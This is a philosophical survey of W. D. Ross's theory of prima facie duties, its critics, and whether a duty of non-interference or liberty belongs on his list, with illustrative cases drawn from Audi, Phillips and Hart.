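Prichard had proposed the word "claim" instead. Ross agreed that it is natural to say that someone who has been made a promise has a claim on the person who made it. But "claim" describes the matter from the promisee's side, and Ross wanted a word for the side of the person who has to act. It is also only a metaphor to say that a man's own character has a claim on him to improve it. In his 1939 lecture *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, Ross adopted E. F. Carritt's suggestion of "responsibilities". Many philosophers now speak of moral reasons. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, recommends this translation because moral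 reasons, like prima facie duties, vary in strength and can favour an act that is wrong on the whole.

### Seven duties reduced to five

Ross began with a list of seven kinds of prima facie duty, which he did not claim was complete or final. Later in the chapter he merged two of them into beneficence.

| Duty | What it rests on | Place in the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, whether explicit or implied | Basic |
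| Reparation | A wrong that one has done | Basic |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done one | Basic |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit | Part of beneficence |
| Beneficence | The possibility of making others more virtuous, more intelligent or happier | Basic |
| Self-improvement | The possibility of making oneself more virtuous or more intelligent | Part of beneficence |
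| Non-maleficence | The possibility of injuring others | Basic |

Ross moved justice under beneficence because he thought happiness in proportion to virtue was itself a good, so bringing it about is one way of producing good. He moved self-improvement there too because virtue and knowledge are equally good in oneself and in other people. Pleasure was harder to treat this way, since few people feel any duty to enjoy themselves. In 1930 Ross suggested that such a duty exists but goes unnoticed because people are already eager to pursue their own pleasure. By 1939 he had changed his mind, and thought it beyond serious doubt that people have a duty to give pleasure to others but not to themselves.

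Beneficence gives people a reason to concern themselves with their neighbours' characters, but Ross agreed with Kant, up to a point, that they cannot make others virtuous by force, since "compulsory virtue would just not be virtue". A magistrate cannot make a man temperate by fining him for drinking at home, even if the fine keeps him sober. Ross thought people could still encourage virtue in others by exposing them to good influences, which is closer to persuasion than to force. This argument against force does not cover pleasure or health, which a person can gain by compulsion.

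Ross derived more specific duties from the basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implied promise to obey and partly from the good that laws do. The duty not to lie arises because a lie usually injures the person who hears it and because people who enter into conversation implicitly promise to say what they think.

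A derived duty can disappear when its sources do. David McNaughton, in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996), gives the example of a father who has to lie to his children when they play the card game Cheat. The game suspends the implied promise to tell the truth and the lies hurt nobody, so nothing seems to count against telling them. Similarly, a very bad government does not serve the general good, so beneficence gives its subjects no reason to obey it.

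### Features of an act and the whole act

Ross called an attribute *parti-resultant* if an act has it because of one element of its nature, and *toti-resultant* if the act has it because of its whole nature. Prima facie rightness is parti-resultant. An act that keeps a promise is right in that respect, whatever else it does, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, whatever its area. Actual rightness is toti-resultant. It depends on everything about the act that matters morally, so no act is actually right merely because it keeps a promise.

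Ross compared prima facie duties to forces. Gravity tends to move a body in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. If an equal force opposes gravity, the body stays where it is, though both forces still act. Ross warned that the comparison is imperfect, because a lie does not *cause* its own wrongness.

Olsen finds the term "toti-resultant" puzzling. Ross held that an act is right because it has a greater balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness than any alternative. But having the greatest balance is a single feature, so actual rightness might seem to be parti-resultant too. Olsen answers that this feature depends on all the morally relevant features of the act, whereas prima facie rightness depends on only one.

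The distinction explains why people can regret doing what they ought to have done. Ross wrote that someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress still recognises a prima facie duty to keep it. For that reason he owes amends and should feel compunction for breaking the promise, but not shame, since he did nothing wrong on the whole.

Ross did not say which duty requires these amends. He first described reparation as resting on a previous wrongful act, but a justified breach of promise is not wrongful. A few pages later he said that reparation arises from injuring others, which can be justified. Or the promise itself may still require the promiser to provide as much of the benefit as he can. The source of the duty matters in cases of interference. Police who halt a procession to let an ambulance through owe the marchers nothing for a harmless delay if amends are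 due only for injuries, but they owe at least an apology if the overridden claim itself calls for amends.

### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

Ross thought the general principles of prima facie duty were self-evident. He meant that a mature person who has thought about them enough needs no more proof of them than of a mathematical axiom, not that everyone sees their truth at once. Children learn that two and two make four from particular pairs of matches or balls on a wire, and then see that it must be so for any pairs. People likewise see first that there is something right about keeping particular promises, and eventually grasp that this is true of any promise.

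Ross held that judgements about what to do in a particular case are only "more or less probable opinions". They are not self-evident, because an act usually has features that count for it and others that count against it, and because it will affect many people in ways the agent cannot foresee. Nor can anyone deduce them, because the only possible premises are the general principles, and no further principle determines how to combine these into a verdict. Ross compared this with judging a poem that is beautiful in some ways and not in others, since nobody calculates from these whether it is beautiful on the whole.

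Ross concluded that there is much truth in calling the right act a fortunate act. When considerations conflict, people take a moral risk whatever they do, although they are more likely to act rightly if they reflect first. He took his motto for such cases from Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." A neighbour who thinks she must stop a dangerous fast can therefore never be sure that stopping it is right, although she can be certain that the fasters' suffering matters.

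Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. He thought that people should give up a conviction if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, which limits the authority his method could give to an indignant majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that historical inquiry might show some strongly felt repulsions to be "relics of a bygone system of totems and fetishes". A town's horror at its neighbours' diet could easily be such a relic, so the town may feel it strongly without knowing that the diet is wrong.

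### A promised 1,000 against an unpromised 1,001

Ross used an example to show that ideal utilitarianism conflicts with what people think. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, who was promised nothing, and that the two acts otherwise have equally good effects. An ideal utilitarian must say that the promiser should break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater difference in good could justify breaking it.

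In a second version, the alternative would give the 1,001 units to A himself. Ross still thought the promiser should keep his promise. A person's claim can thus hold even when ignoring it would benefit him slightly more, although a much larger gain might override it.

Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking them weakens it. Suppose that keeping the promise adds 5 units and breaking it subtracts 4. Keeping it is worth 1,005 units and breaking it only 997, so the utilitarian agrees with Ross. But Ross pointed out that one can always raise the benefit to B until it outweighs these effects. If B would gain 1,010 units, breaking the promise is worth 1,006 after the loss of trust, and the utilitarian must again recommend breaking it for the sake of a single unit. Ross also asked about two men dying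 alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but few people would say that the promise no longer counts.

In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross suggested thinking of a promised benefit as *n* times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where *n* is always greater than one. If *n* were two, a promise to provide a benefit worth 1,000 units would hold until the alternative was worth more than 2,000. He did not think anyone could give *n* a definite value, but he believed it was larger for explicit promises than for casual ones.

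Ross's critic Pickard-Cambridge argued that if merely making a promise creates an obligation, all promises should bind equally. Yet everyone thinks it worse to miss a dinner party than an At Home, an open reception where one guest's absence hardly matters. Ross thought people recognise a single responsibility to the host, whose strength is in effect the product of how much the host values the promised service and how firmly the guest gave his word. He therefore rejected the alternative explanation that a fixed duty to keep promises combines with a separate duty not to leave the host with an empty chair.

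### The greatest balance of rightness

Ross's general rule, which covers any number of duties, is that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, of all the acts possible for the agent. In one passage he wrote more loosely, as if people should find their most pressing duty and carry it out. Olsen shows that the two rules can give different answers. Suppose one act would fulfil a duty of strength five, and another would fulfil two duties of strengths four and three. The first act fulfils the strongest duty, but the second has the greater total and seems to be right.

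The rule compares all the available acts, so it can rank a mild interference above both a severe one and none at all. Suppose a woman's fast may be damaging her heart. Confining her until she eats might have a rightness of ten, for protecting her health, and a wrongness of seven, for overriding her claim to decide. Delaying the fast for an hour while a doctor examines her might have a rightness of eight and a wrongness of two. The balance is then three for confinement and six for the examination. If leaving her alone counts as zero, the examination is right, even though confinement would protect her more.

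These numbers are invented, and Ross did not think anyone could measure duties so exactly. If no doctor is available, confinement comes out ahead on these figures by three to nothing. Mill, unlike Ross, would have rejected the ten, because he did not allow an adult's own good to count in favour of compulsion at all.

### Why injuring is worse than failing to help

Ross thought non-maleficence was distinct from beneficence and more stringent. People do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. He argued that people recognise the duty not to harm others before the duty to do them good, which is why early codes such as the Ten Commandments consist mostly of prohibitions.

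*Theories about the Ground of Rightness* makes a more general argument. Suppose one act gives A ten units of pleasure and causes B six units of pain, while another gives A four units of pleasure and hurts nobody. Both leave a net gain of four, so a utilitarian should be indifferent between them. Ross thought that hurting one person to please another requires a substantially greater benefit, because other people are not "pawns in the game of producing the maximum of pleasure". He still allowed a large enough good to outweigh the harm, so the duty is not absolute.

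McNaughton distinguishes two reasons why killing one person to save another may be wrong. If the lives are equally valuable, beneficence does not favour either act, so any separate duty of non-maleficence decides against killing, even if it is weaker than beneficence. A stronger view is that no amount of good could outweigh certain very serious harms, such as killing an innocent child. McNaughton finds this view plausible, and it would create something close to an absolute prohibition within a theory of prima facie duties.

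If non-maleficence is the more stringent duty because killing is so bad, it is puzzling that one should not kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Phillips, who is otherwise sympathetic to Ross, would drop non-maleficence from the list partly for this reason. He would treat the wish to injure someone as an evil in addition to the injury. This explains why malice is worse than neglect, but a reluctant killer also injures his victim, and the proposal fits poorly with Ross's view that duties concern acts, not motives.

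The same puzzle arises for a duty of non-interference. Locking up one innocent preacher might prevent a mob from silencing two others. If interference is only something bad to be minimised, officials should lock him up. If each person has a claim against the officials, the greater number of threatened preachers still counts, but it has to outweigh the one preacher's claim, which the officials themselves would override.

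### Fittingness in *Foundations of Ethics*

Ross revised his account in lectures at Aberdeen in 1935 and 1936, which he published as *Foundations of Ethics* in 1939. He borrowed from C. D. Broad, who had proposed that the rightness of an act depends both on its usefulness and on how well it fits the situation. In Broad's example, a man is helping to fill a post, and one of the weaker candidates has done him a service. Preferring that candidate fits one aspect of the situation, since it rewards a benefactor, but it also breaks faith with the institution and is unjust to the other candidates.

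In *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, Ross thought Broad should treat usefulness as one of the things that make an act fitting, since Broad had described rightness as a kind of fittingness. Ross also thought that an act must fit the situation in which the agent performs it, not the later events it causes. If a true answer later leads someone to a false conclusion, that is a harmful consequence rather than a failure to fit.

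According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross's 1939 account reversed the order of explanation. In 1930 he had defined a prima facie duty as what would be one's actual duty if nothing else mattered. In 1939 he started from an act's fittingness to one aspect of a situation and built the overall verdict from that. The change makes it easier to say what remains of a duty when it is overridden. The 1930 definition describes what would be true in a simpler situation, but on the 1939 account, breaking a promise remains unfitting in one respect in the actual situation. Ross called it a "hard fact" that such an act is morally unsuitable in so far as it breaks a promise, even when one ought to do it.

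Ross also changed his mind about whether doing one's duty requires success. In 1930 he held that someone who has promised to return a book does his duty if it arrives, even if he packed it carelessly, but not if a postman steals it, even if he packed it carefully. Zimmerman, in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, calls this the Objective View and notes that Ross had repudiated it by 1939. *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* holds that people have a duty only to set themselves to do what they promised.

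The revision affects people who interfere on good evidence and turn out to be mistaken. Suppose a neighbour smells gas, breaks a man's window to rescue him and finds only a faulty drain. On the earlier view she may have acted wrongly, although nobody should blame her, whereas on the later view she may have done her duty. She may still owe him a new window on either view, because she damaged his property even though she meant well.

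### Pickard-Cambridge's promises

Pickard-Cambridge wanted to show that ideal utilitarians explain ordinary views about promises better than Ross does. *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* describes several cases, including that of the violin string, in which a promise seems to lapse because keeping it would benefit nobody. In another, a man promises his vicar to send a piano to the parish hall on Thursday, then learns that the concert the vicar wanted it for has been cancelled. Ross replied, as before, that one should interpret promises by their spirit. Both men assumed that the piano would be of some use.

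The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a utilitarian reply, that people assume such conditions because keeping the promise would do no good without them. But people can also agree to rule such conditions out. Ross imagined a sick man who promises to do something for a friend "however ill and weak I am". If he then becomes very ill, keeping the promise may cause him more pain than it saves his friend, but the promise still counts because both men had this possibility in mind. Their agreement therefore matters independently of what would do the most good.

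Consent to interference also has unspoken conditions. A man who asks his friends to hide his cigarettes does not allow them to search his house every week, and he probably expects to get the cigarettes back if he gives up trying to quit. His consent does not cover more than he agreed to, even if going further would be good for his lungs.

Pickard-Cambridge also described a rich miser who poses as a pauper and obtains a promise of £100. Ross tentatively replied that people talk on the understanding that they will tell the truth, and the miser's lie removed the basis of the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this understanding would have to require people to tell the whole truth, which sellers, for instance, need not do. But Ross needs only an understanding that people will not lie, because the miser lied about his money and did not merely keep quiet about it.

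Ross had more trouble with the case of a poor man who receives a similar promise and then becomes rich. He suggested that a person with a very delicate sense of honour might still pay because they had carelessly promised without conditions, or that the promise was in spirit a promise to a poor man. The first suggestion is hard to believe, since carelessness seems a weak reason to give money to a rich man. The second is better, though Ross could not show that both men had understood the promise that way.

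His own counterexamples are stronger. A foreigner might misunderstand an idiom and believe, through no fault of the speaker, that he has been promised something. If he doesn't get it, he will be as disappointed as if there had been a promise. The speaker may decide to help him out of kindness, but does not feel bound as he would by a promise, so disappointment cannot be what makes promises binding.

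In another case, a dying man gives his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person. Nobody else knows about the promise, and a fourth person could make better use of the property. Ross called breaking this promise an "outrageous breach of trust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ross elsewhere said keeping a promise brings some satisfaction to the person who received it, which is impossible if that person is dead. He would have to give up that remark to keep the example. Later ideal utilitarians treated keeping promises as good in itself, or breaking them as bad in itself. This lets them agree with Ross about nearly every case, but only by giving promises a weight that does not come from their further effects.

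### The charges of no ranking and no system

Pickard-Cambridge's most general complaint was that Ross decides between duties "on no principle at all". A man could follow one principle today and the opposite tomorrow, and claim each time to know by intuition which was stronger. John Rawls made a similar objection in 1971, arguing that rational discussion ends without reasonable criteria for weighing principles against each other, and that a theory without such criteria is "but half a conception".

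Ross denied that his principles were inconsistent. He argued that it may be right to keep a promise when doing so slightly harms a third person and wrong when it harms him greatly, and that anybody can see what makes the difference. He added that ideal utilitarians have no formula for comparing knowledge with pleasure, so they too rely on an opinion that one is the greater good. Nor did he think that a theory is more likely to be true because it is easier to apply. He admitted that his own is harder to apply in borderline cases, where one must estimate the consequences and then weigh the promise against them. But he thought that perhaps nine promises in ten raise no difficulty, whereas a utilitarian has to look in every case for some slight advantage in breaking the promise.

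Ross did rank some duties, though he found no general rules for comparing them. He thought that non-maleficence usually outweighs beneficence, and that a "great deal of stringency" belongs to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services. Rawls ranked his own principles strictly, so that no gain in fair distribution could justify violating a basic right. This gives definite answers, but only by making some claims absolute against others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects on Ross's behalf that a trivial violation might be justified if it massively benefited the worst-off.

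Ross's theory leaves more room for argument than his critics allowed. If actual rightness depends on all the morally relevant features of an act, two acts that share those features must receive the same verdict. A council that forbids long fasts but permits equally dangerous mountain climbing has to find a relevant difference between them. Its members might disagree about whether climbers understand the risk better, and evidence could settle that. But if two members agree on every fact and still weigh liberty against safety differently, Ross offers them no further test, and Rawls's objection holds.

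H. W. B. Joseph had a different complaint, writing in *Some Problems in Ethics* (1931) that "our obligations are not a heap of unrelated obligations". Ross's reply was that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than" symmetry or a hasty simplicity. Moore, who defended a single duty, had said much the same about his own list of goods. McNaughton adds that Ross did organise ordinary morality, by deriving many familiar duties from a few basic ones. A system can have more than one basic principle, as Euclid's geometry does with its five axioms.

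McNaughton also shows how people can argue about the list without simply reporting their intuitions. They can shorten it by deriving one duty from the others, as Ross did with justice, or lengthen it by finding a moral consideration that none of the listed duties explains. Ross did not list a duty of non-interference. To add one, a critic would need a case in which interfering with someone is prima facie wrong even though it injures nobody, breaks no promise and does at least as much good as leaving them alone.

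## Whether liberty belongs on Ross's list, 1929 to 2004

Ross's list includes no duty of non-interference, yet Ross wrote that the list seemed to cover, in principle, all the ways prima facie duties arise. If people have a duty of non-interference, either it derives from the listed duties, as the duty not to lie does, or the list is incomplete.

Suppose a woman in the fasting community plans to live on water alone for two weeks. The nurse next door is worried about her, and every night stirs a tasteless, nourishing powder into the jug the woman keeps on their shared landing. The woman ends the fast in better health than she otherwise would have, believes she kept it, and never learns the truth. The nurse interfered by preventing her from fasting on water alone, though she did so kindly and without obvious harm. Many people would think something counts against what the nurse did, even if the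 danger to the woman's life justified it. Anyone who sees nothing wrong in it has no reason, so far, to add to Ross's list.

### Interference as injury

Ross held that some things are bad in themselves, and he based non-maleficence, the prima facie duty not to bring them upon others, on that fact. Most interference brings such things. When police drag a man out of a meeting, he suffers bruises and humiliation, and a fine takes away money that its owner would have enjoyed. Garrett suggests in a 2003 essay for students, *A Simple and Usable (Although Incomplete) Ethical Theory*, that Ross could have placed the duty to avoid coercion under non-injury.

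The powder did the woman at most a small injury of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ross's goods in 1930 as virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and happiness in proportion to virtue. The woman is healthy and content, and she is no less virtuous, because she fasted from the same devotion as before. She has lost a little knowledge, since she wrongly believes she drank only water, but Ross thought isolated facts less worth knowing than general principles.

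The woman's false belief also seems to be the wrong injury to point to, because the nurse could not put everything right by confessing. A confession would only tell the woman what she had to complain about.

One could call her loss of control over her own fast an injury, and people do use the word this way. But "injury" then means acting against a person's will in a matter that is hers to decide, rather than bringing about something bad in itself, and this assumes the duty of non-interference instead of deriving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a similar gap in Ross's account of lying. A beneficial lie may injure nobody in his sense, yet it bypasses another person's will in an objectionable way, as the nurse did without speaking.

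In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton contrasts two ways a duty can derive from a more basic one. The duty to pay debts always counts, because anyone in debt has at least implicitly promised to repay. The duty not to lie can lapse, as it does in the card game Cheat. If non-interference derives from non-maleficence, it resembles the duty not to lie, and it counts against most interference but not against the powder.

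### Liberty as a means to good

Beneficence also usually favours leaving people alone, since adults tend to know what pleases them and, as Mill stressed, learn by managing their own affairs.

But when interfering does more good than leaving someone alone, beneficence favours interfering. The powder protected the woman's health with almost no drawback, so beneficence gives the nurse a reason to use it. Ross could have added liberty to his list of goods, which would give the nurse a reason to weigh against the health benefits. Beneficence, however, requires people to produce as much good as they can, so it would then give her a reason to override one person's choice whenever that protected the choices of two others.

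### Implicit promises

Ross defined an implicit promise as conduct by which we intentionally lead others to count on us to act in a certain way in their interest. The nurse might object that the powder *was* in the woman's interest. Ross's 1939 description of promises avoids this objection. According to *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, the promised act need only be something the other person regards as a service, and the woman certainly wants people not to interfere with her fast.

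It is harder to show that the nurse promised anything. She may have lived next door for years without meddling, but Ross distinguished relying on someone not to change from relying on her sense of duty, and thought that only a promise invites the second kind of reliance. If the woman expects no powder because the nurse has never meddled before, she is relying on the nurse not to change. If she expects none because the nurse must know it would be wrong, she is assuming that the nurse already has a duty, so her expectation cannot create that duty.

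Strangers pose another difficulty. McNaughton notes that a traveller in an unfamiliar society, who cannot tell whether its people are friendly or hostile, has no implicit agreement with them to tell the truth. Presumably he has not promised to leave them alone either. It would be odd if nothing therefore counted against his locking one of them in a hut for an hour, as long as she slept through it and came to no harm.

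Ross identified one promise that protects people from state interference. In *The Ethics of Punishment* (1929), he called the whole system of law a promise to the members of a community that the state will not punish them unless they do something it has prohibited. If no law forbids fasting, a council that fines people for fasting breaks this promise. But the promise does not prevent the council from passing a law against fasting next week.

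### What offenders lose and the innocent keep

Ross wrote the 1929 article against utilitarians who justify punishment only by its effects, such as deterring crime and reforming criminals. He argued that they must regard punishment as no different in kind from quarantine, which also imposes on some people for the good of everyone. On their view, a government that could not find the real offenders might be justified in punishing innocent people on manufactured evidence.

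Ross thought that officials have a prima facie *right* to punish criminals. He was not convinced that the state has a duty to make them suffer because they deserve it, as many opponents of utilitarianism held. Anyone who has a right to life or property also has a duty to respect the same right in others, and Ross held that a person who fails in this duty loses the "main element" of his own right. If he has killed someone, the community may kill him, impose a lesser penalty or spare him, depending on what its interest and his own good require.

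People who have respected the rights of others keep their own. Ross saw a "strong and distinctive objection" to penalising them for the good of the community "or even" for their own good. A council that proposed fining adults for fasting, to protect their health, would face this objection no matter how well the fine worked. Ross also wrote that the state has a prima facie duty not to "inconvenience or injure innocent people in the public interest". This comes close to a duty of non-interference, since an inconvenience may be too slight to call an injury. But it is a duty of the state, and Ross did not say whether a private person such as the nurse has it too.

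Ross allowed that it might be right to punish an innocent man "that the whole nation perish not". In that case, he thought, the duty to consider the general interest outweighs the separate duty of justice, which still applies.

For example, the state might confine a thief in prison and a traveller in quarantine. The thief's crime cancelled most of the state's duty to leave him at liberty, so little of that duty remains to be outweighed, and the state owes him no apology. The traveller has done nothing to weaken her claim to liberty. The danger of infection overrides that claim, but the state should release her as soon as she can no longer infect others, and it may owe her compensation for lost wages.

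Offenders keep some of their rights. Ross thought it unjust to punish very slight offences very severely, even if no milder penalty would deter people. He thought that when sheep-stealing was punishable by hanging, it was a less serious miscarriage of justice for a sheep-stealer to escape punishment entirely than to be hanged. A sheep-stealer therefore keeps his claim against being hanged, although he has lost his claim against some milder penalty.

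Rosebury, in *The Theory of the Offender's Forfeited Right*, remarks that philosophers usually discuss whether an offender must have forfeited a right before the state may punish him, or whether forfeiting it is enough, but rarely ask whether the idea of a forfeitable right is illuminating. Saying that he has forfeited a right might just be another way of saying that the state may punish him. Ross did give a reason for the loss, which is that rights and duties go together. But if a thief has lost his claim to liberty, it is unclear why a passer-by may not lock him in a cellar. Ross gave the right to punish only to people acting within their own jurisdiction, and the thief's loss does not explain that limit.

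McNaughton quotes Ross's appendix on punishment in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which calls the duty of reward and punishment "derivative" and places it under beneficence, the duty to produce as much good as possible, since it is better for the good to be happy and the bad unhappy than the reverse. In 1929 Ross had agreed that happiness should match merit, but he doubted that punishing particular crimes would bring this about, because criminals may be "more sinned against than sinning". McNaughton adds that if an offender has already suffered enough, punishing him may do no good and so may not be even prima facie right.

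Ross also narrowed his use of the word "justice". In 1929 he counted the duty not to punish the innocent as a duty of justice, but by 1930 he used the word only for matching happiness to merit, which he treated as part of beneficence. A separate protection for innocent people would then have to come from non-maleficence or from the promise contained in the law, and neither covers every case of interference.

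### Claims against being used for other people's pleasure

In 1939 Ross came closer to recognising a general claim against interference. In *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, he remarks that people have "definite rights, or at least claims", not to be made means to other people's pleasure, and that others should respect these claims unless the community would gain very considerably by overriding them.

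Ross supported his criticism of utilitarianism with a passage from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher. Butler imagined a man who uses fraud or violence to take what another has earned and gives it to a third person, whose pleasure makes up for the owner's vexation and loss of enjoyment. Butler thought the act would be vicious even if it had no further bad effects.

On this view, a council wrongs the fasters, at least prima facie, if it bans long fasts because the sight of them upsets the neighbours. The ban makes the fasters a means to the neighbours' comfort. The nurse, however, acted for the woman's own good and not for anyone else's pleasure, so the claim that Ross described in 1939 does not count against her use of the powder.

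### Audi's duty to enhance and preserve freedom

The American philosopher Robert Audi added two duties to Ross's list in *The Good in the Right* (2004). One concerns liberty, which Audi (2005) stated in *Moral Foundations of Liberal Democracy, Secular Reasons, and Liberal Neutrality* as "a prima facie obligation to enhance and preserve freedom". The other is a duty to treat people respectfully in the *manner* of our actions. A professor criticising a student's research, for instance, should watch her tone of voice and even her facial expression. Audi spoke of ten principles in all, presumably counting honesty separately from keeping promises.

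On Audi's list, the nurse's use of the powder is prima facie wrong because it took away the woman's freedom to fast as she chose. But Audi words the duty as one to protect and increase freedom as well as to refrain from reducing it. If the fast might have killed the woman, the powder also preserved her freedom to make all her later choices, so the same duty counts both for and against using it. Garrett separates the two parts in his own proposed duty of respect for freedom. He says we should avoid coercing others as far as possible, and we should help to empower those who lack the means to act, for example by supporting basic health care and education. The first part is closer to a duty of non-interference, but it does not clearly apply to the nurse, who used stealth rather than coercion.

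Audi's duty of manner may apply, since secretly dosing someone is a disrespectful way to help her. But a nurse who openly and politely took the jug away would still be interfering. The duty missing from Ross's list therefore seems to be narrower than Audi's duty concerning freedom and broader than Garrett's. It is a duty not to prevent people, openly or secretly, from acting on their own choices, and it does not require increasing freedom in general.

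Audi supported his principles by pointing to wide agreement in practice, observing that people everywhere want freedom of movement and of speech, and that they can treat a promise as a reason to act without agreeing on any principle about promises. This agreement is good evidence that people give weight to freedom, but not that the duty to respect it is basic, because people who valued freedom only for the happiness it brings would want it just as much. Cases like the nurse's are better evidence because they separate freedom from its usual benefits. Neither kind of evidence shows how much weight the duty has. Garrett notes that people who accept both non-injury and respect for freedom may still disagree about abortion, because they value fetal life and the freedom of adults differently.

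Audi also argued that a self-evident principle can still follow from something more general. In *The Good in the Right* he derived all of Ross's duties from Kant's categorical imperative, mainly from its formula of humanity, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means. This formula suits a duty of non-interference well. The nurse, for example, cared about the woman's health but ignored her capacity to decide for herself.

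Thomas Hurka, in *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant*, accepts Audi's account of self-evidence and finds Ross's duties "unimpeachable" as a starting point. He disagrees with Audi's attempt to join Ross to Kant, which makes even the duty to promote pleasure depend on respect for rational personhood. That is hard to believe, because it seems good to relieve a baby's pain for much the same reason as an adult's, although the baby cannot yet reason. McNaughton wondered whether duties with a single theoretical basis would still be distinct. If they were not, the conflict between saving the woman's life and respecting her choice would become a conflict between two demands of respect, and the formula does not determine which is stronger.

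Audi treated deriving Ross's duties from Kant's principle as optional, and his case for liberal democracy does not depend on that derivation. Someone can therefore add a duty concerning liberty to Ross's list, as medical ethicists added respect for autonomy, without accepting Kant's principle.

### Phillips's list without non-maleficence

Phillips's 2019 proposal to drop non-maleficence also rests on his view of how Ross's other duties work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the core of Ross's theory is the idea of an *agent-relative intensifier*, a fact about one's relation to another person that strengthens a reason one already has to benefit that person. If a man can do equal good for a stranger or for someone who once helped him, gratitude strengthens his reason to help the second. Phillips explains fidelity and reparation in the same way. Non-maleficence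 does not fit this account because it is not a duty to promote any good.

Without non-maleficence, a duty not to interfere can no longer derive from a special duty not to injure. The pain and frustration that interference causes would still be bad, but officials would be allowed to cause them to prevent slightly more pain and frustration. Phillips finds an extra evil in *wanting* to injure someone, which would make it worse for a council to ban fasting out of spite than out of concern. But the nurse had no such wish, nor do most people who interfere with others for their own good. Robert Shaver makes a related objection, that people who harm others may want only the benefits and not the harm.

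Phillips's view also seems to weaken promises not to interfere. Suppose the nurse had promised not to touch the jug, and that a promise doubles the strength of her reason to provide a good. If being left alone were worth five units of good to the woman, the promise would make it count as ten. But if being left alone gave her none of the things Ross considered good, there would be nothing to double, and the nurse would have no reason to keep her promise. Ross held in 1939 that a promise creates a claim regardless of how much benefit keeping it brings.

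A follower of Phillips could add liberty to the list of goods, giving the promise something to double. But without a promise or some other special tie, everyone's liberty would count equally, and officials could still lock up one preacher to keep two others free.

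## The presumption of liberty and its critics, 1955 to the present

Audi and Phillips disagreed about which considerations people ought to weigh. Since the 1950s, many liberal philosophers have instead defended freedom with a procedural claim, the presumption of liberty. They hold that a person who acts freely owes nobody a reason, while anyone who interferes with her does. Mill relied on a version of this presumption when he put the burden of proof on the defenders of prohibitions.

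### Burdens and weights

*Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of libertarianism, defines the presumption as letting people do anything they are able to do, without first having to show that there is no good reason against it. Anyone who objects must give a sufficient reason.

A presumption settles who must give reasons and who wins if nobody gives any, but not how strong the reasons have to be. Suppose a council is considering a fine for long fasts, and nobody speaks for or against it. Under the presumption, the council should reject the fine. If a doctor then reports that three fasters fainted last year, the presumption does not settle whether that is enough to justify the fine. Criminal courts have a separate rule for each matter. One places the burden of proof on the prosecution, and the other requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court could keep the first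 rule and still convict whenever guilt was slightly more likely than innocence.

A weight, unlike a presumption, still counts after the opposing case has been made. Suppose the freedom to fast has a weight of four and the fine would do six units of good. The fine is justified, but the freedom keeps its weight of four, and the council may owe the fasters something for overriding it. If the fasters had only a presumption in their favour, the council would meet its burden by proving that the fine would do six units of good, and would have nothing to make up for. A prima facie duty of non-interference implies a presumption, since the duty decides every case in which nothing opposes it. But someone could accept the presumption without the duty, perhaps because officials so often make mistakes about other people's lives.

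Defenders of the presumption usually want it to carry some weight as well. In *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Meany (2026) compares the presumption of liberty with the presumption of innocence and adds that more severe interference needs a stronger justification. Without a requirement like this, a council could defeat the presumption with any reason, however slight.

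### Hart's argument from rights to freedom

In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that nobody could have moral rights of any kind unless everyone had an equal right to be free, which he called a natural right. A natural right, according to *Hart on Rights*, a set of Pomona College course notes, does not come from any social interaction, as a right under a promise does. In Hohfeld's terms, the right to be free gives every adult capable of choice a claim that others not coerce or restrain him, except to hinder coercion or restraint, and a privilege to do anything that does not coerce or restrain other people and is not designed to injure them.

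Hart's argument starts from a theory of rights in which anyone who has a right has a justification for controlling someone else's freedom. A woman who has lent money can insist on repayment or let the debtor off, so she controls the debtor's conduct in this matter. Hart could imagine a moral code that told people what was right and wrong without giving anyone this kind of control. He did not argue against such a code, so he stated his argument as a conditional, beginning with "if".

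In the reconstruction given by Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart next asks why controlling another person's freedom should need any justification, and answers that the other person has a right to be free. He supported this with what he called special rights, which arise from dealings or relationships between particular people. A promise gives another person a claim over part of the promiser's conduct, and consent does much the same. If a woman asks her sister to take away her prayer mat and make her eat after ten days, the sister may do so on the eleventh day, though the neighbour may not. Special rights can also arise without a promise. If the households of a village ration their well during a drought, those who have kept to the ration have a right that the others who benefit do the same. Hart also counted a parent's right to a child's obedience as a special right.

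A person who defends his interference by saying "you promised" concedes that he would otherwise have had no business interfering. General rights, such as freedom of speech, apply the same idea directly, since people assert them when somebody without any special right tries to stop them. Hart concluded that people who claim either kind of right already assume a right to be free. But in his view, nobody has an unconditional right to do any particular thing, and special conditions can justify coercion.

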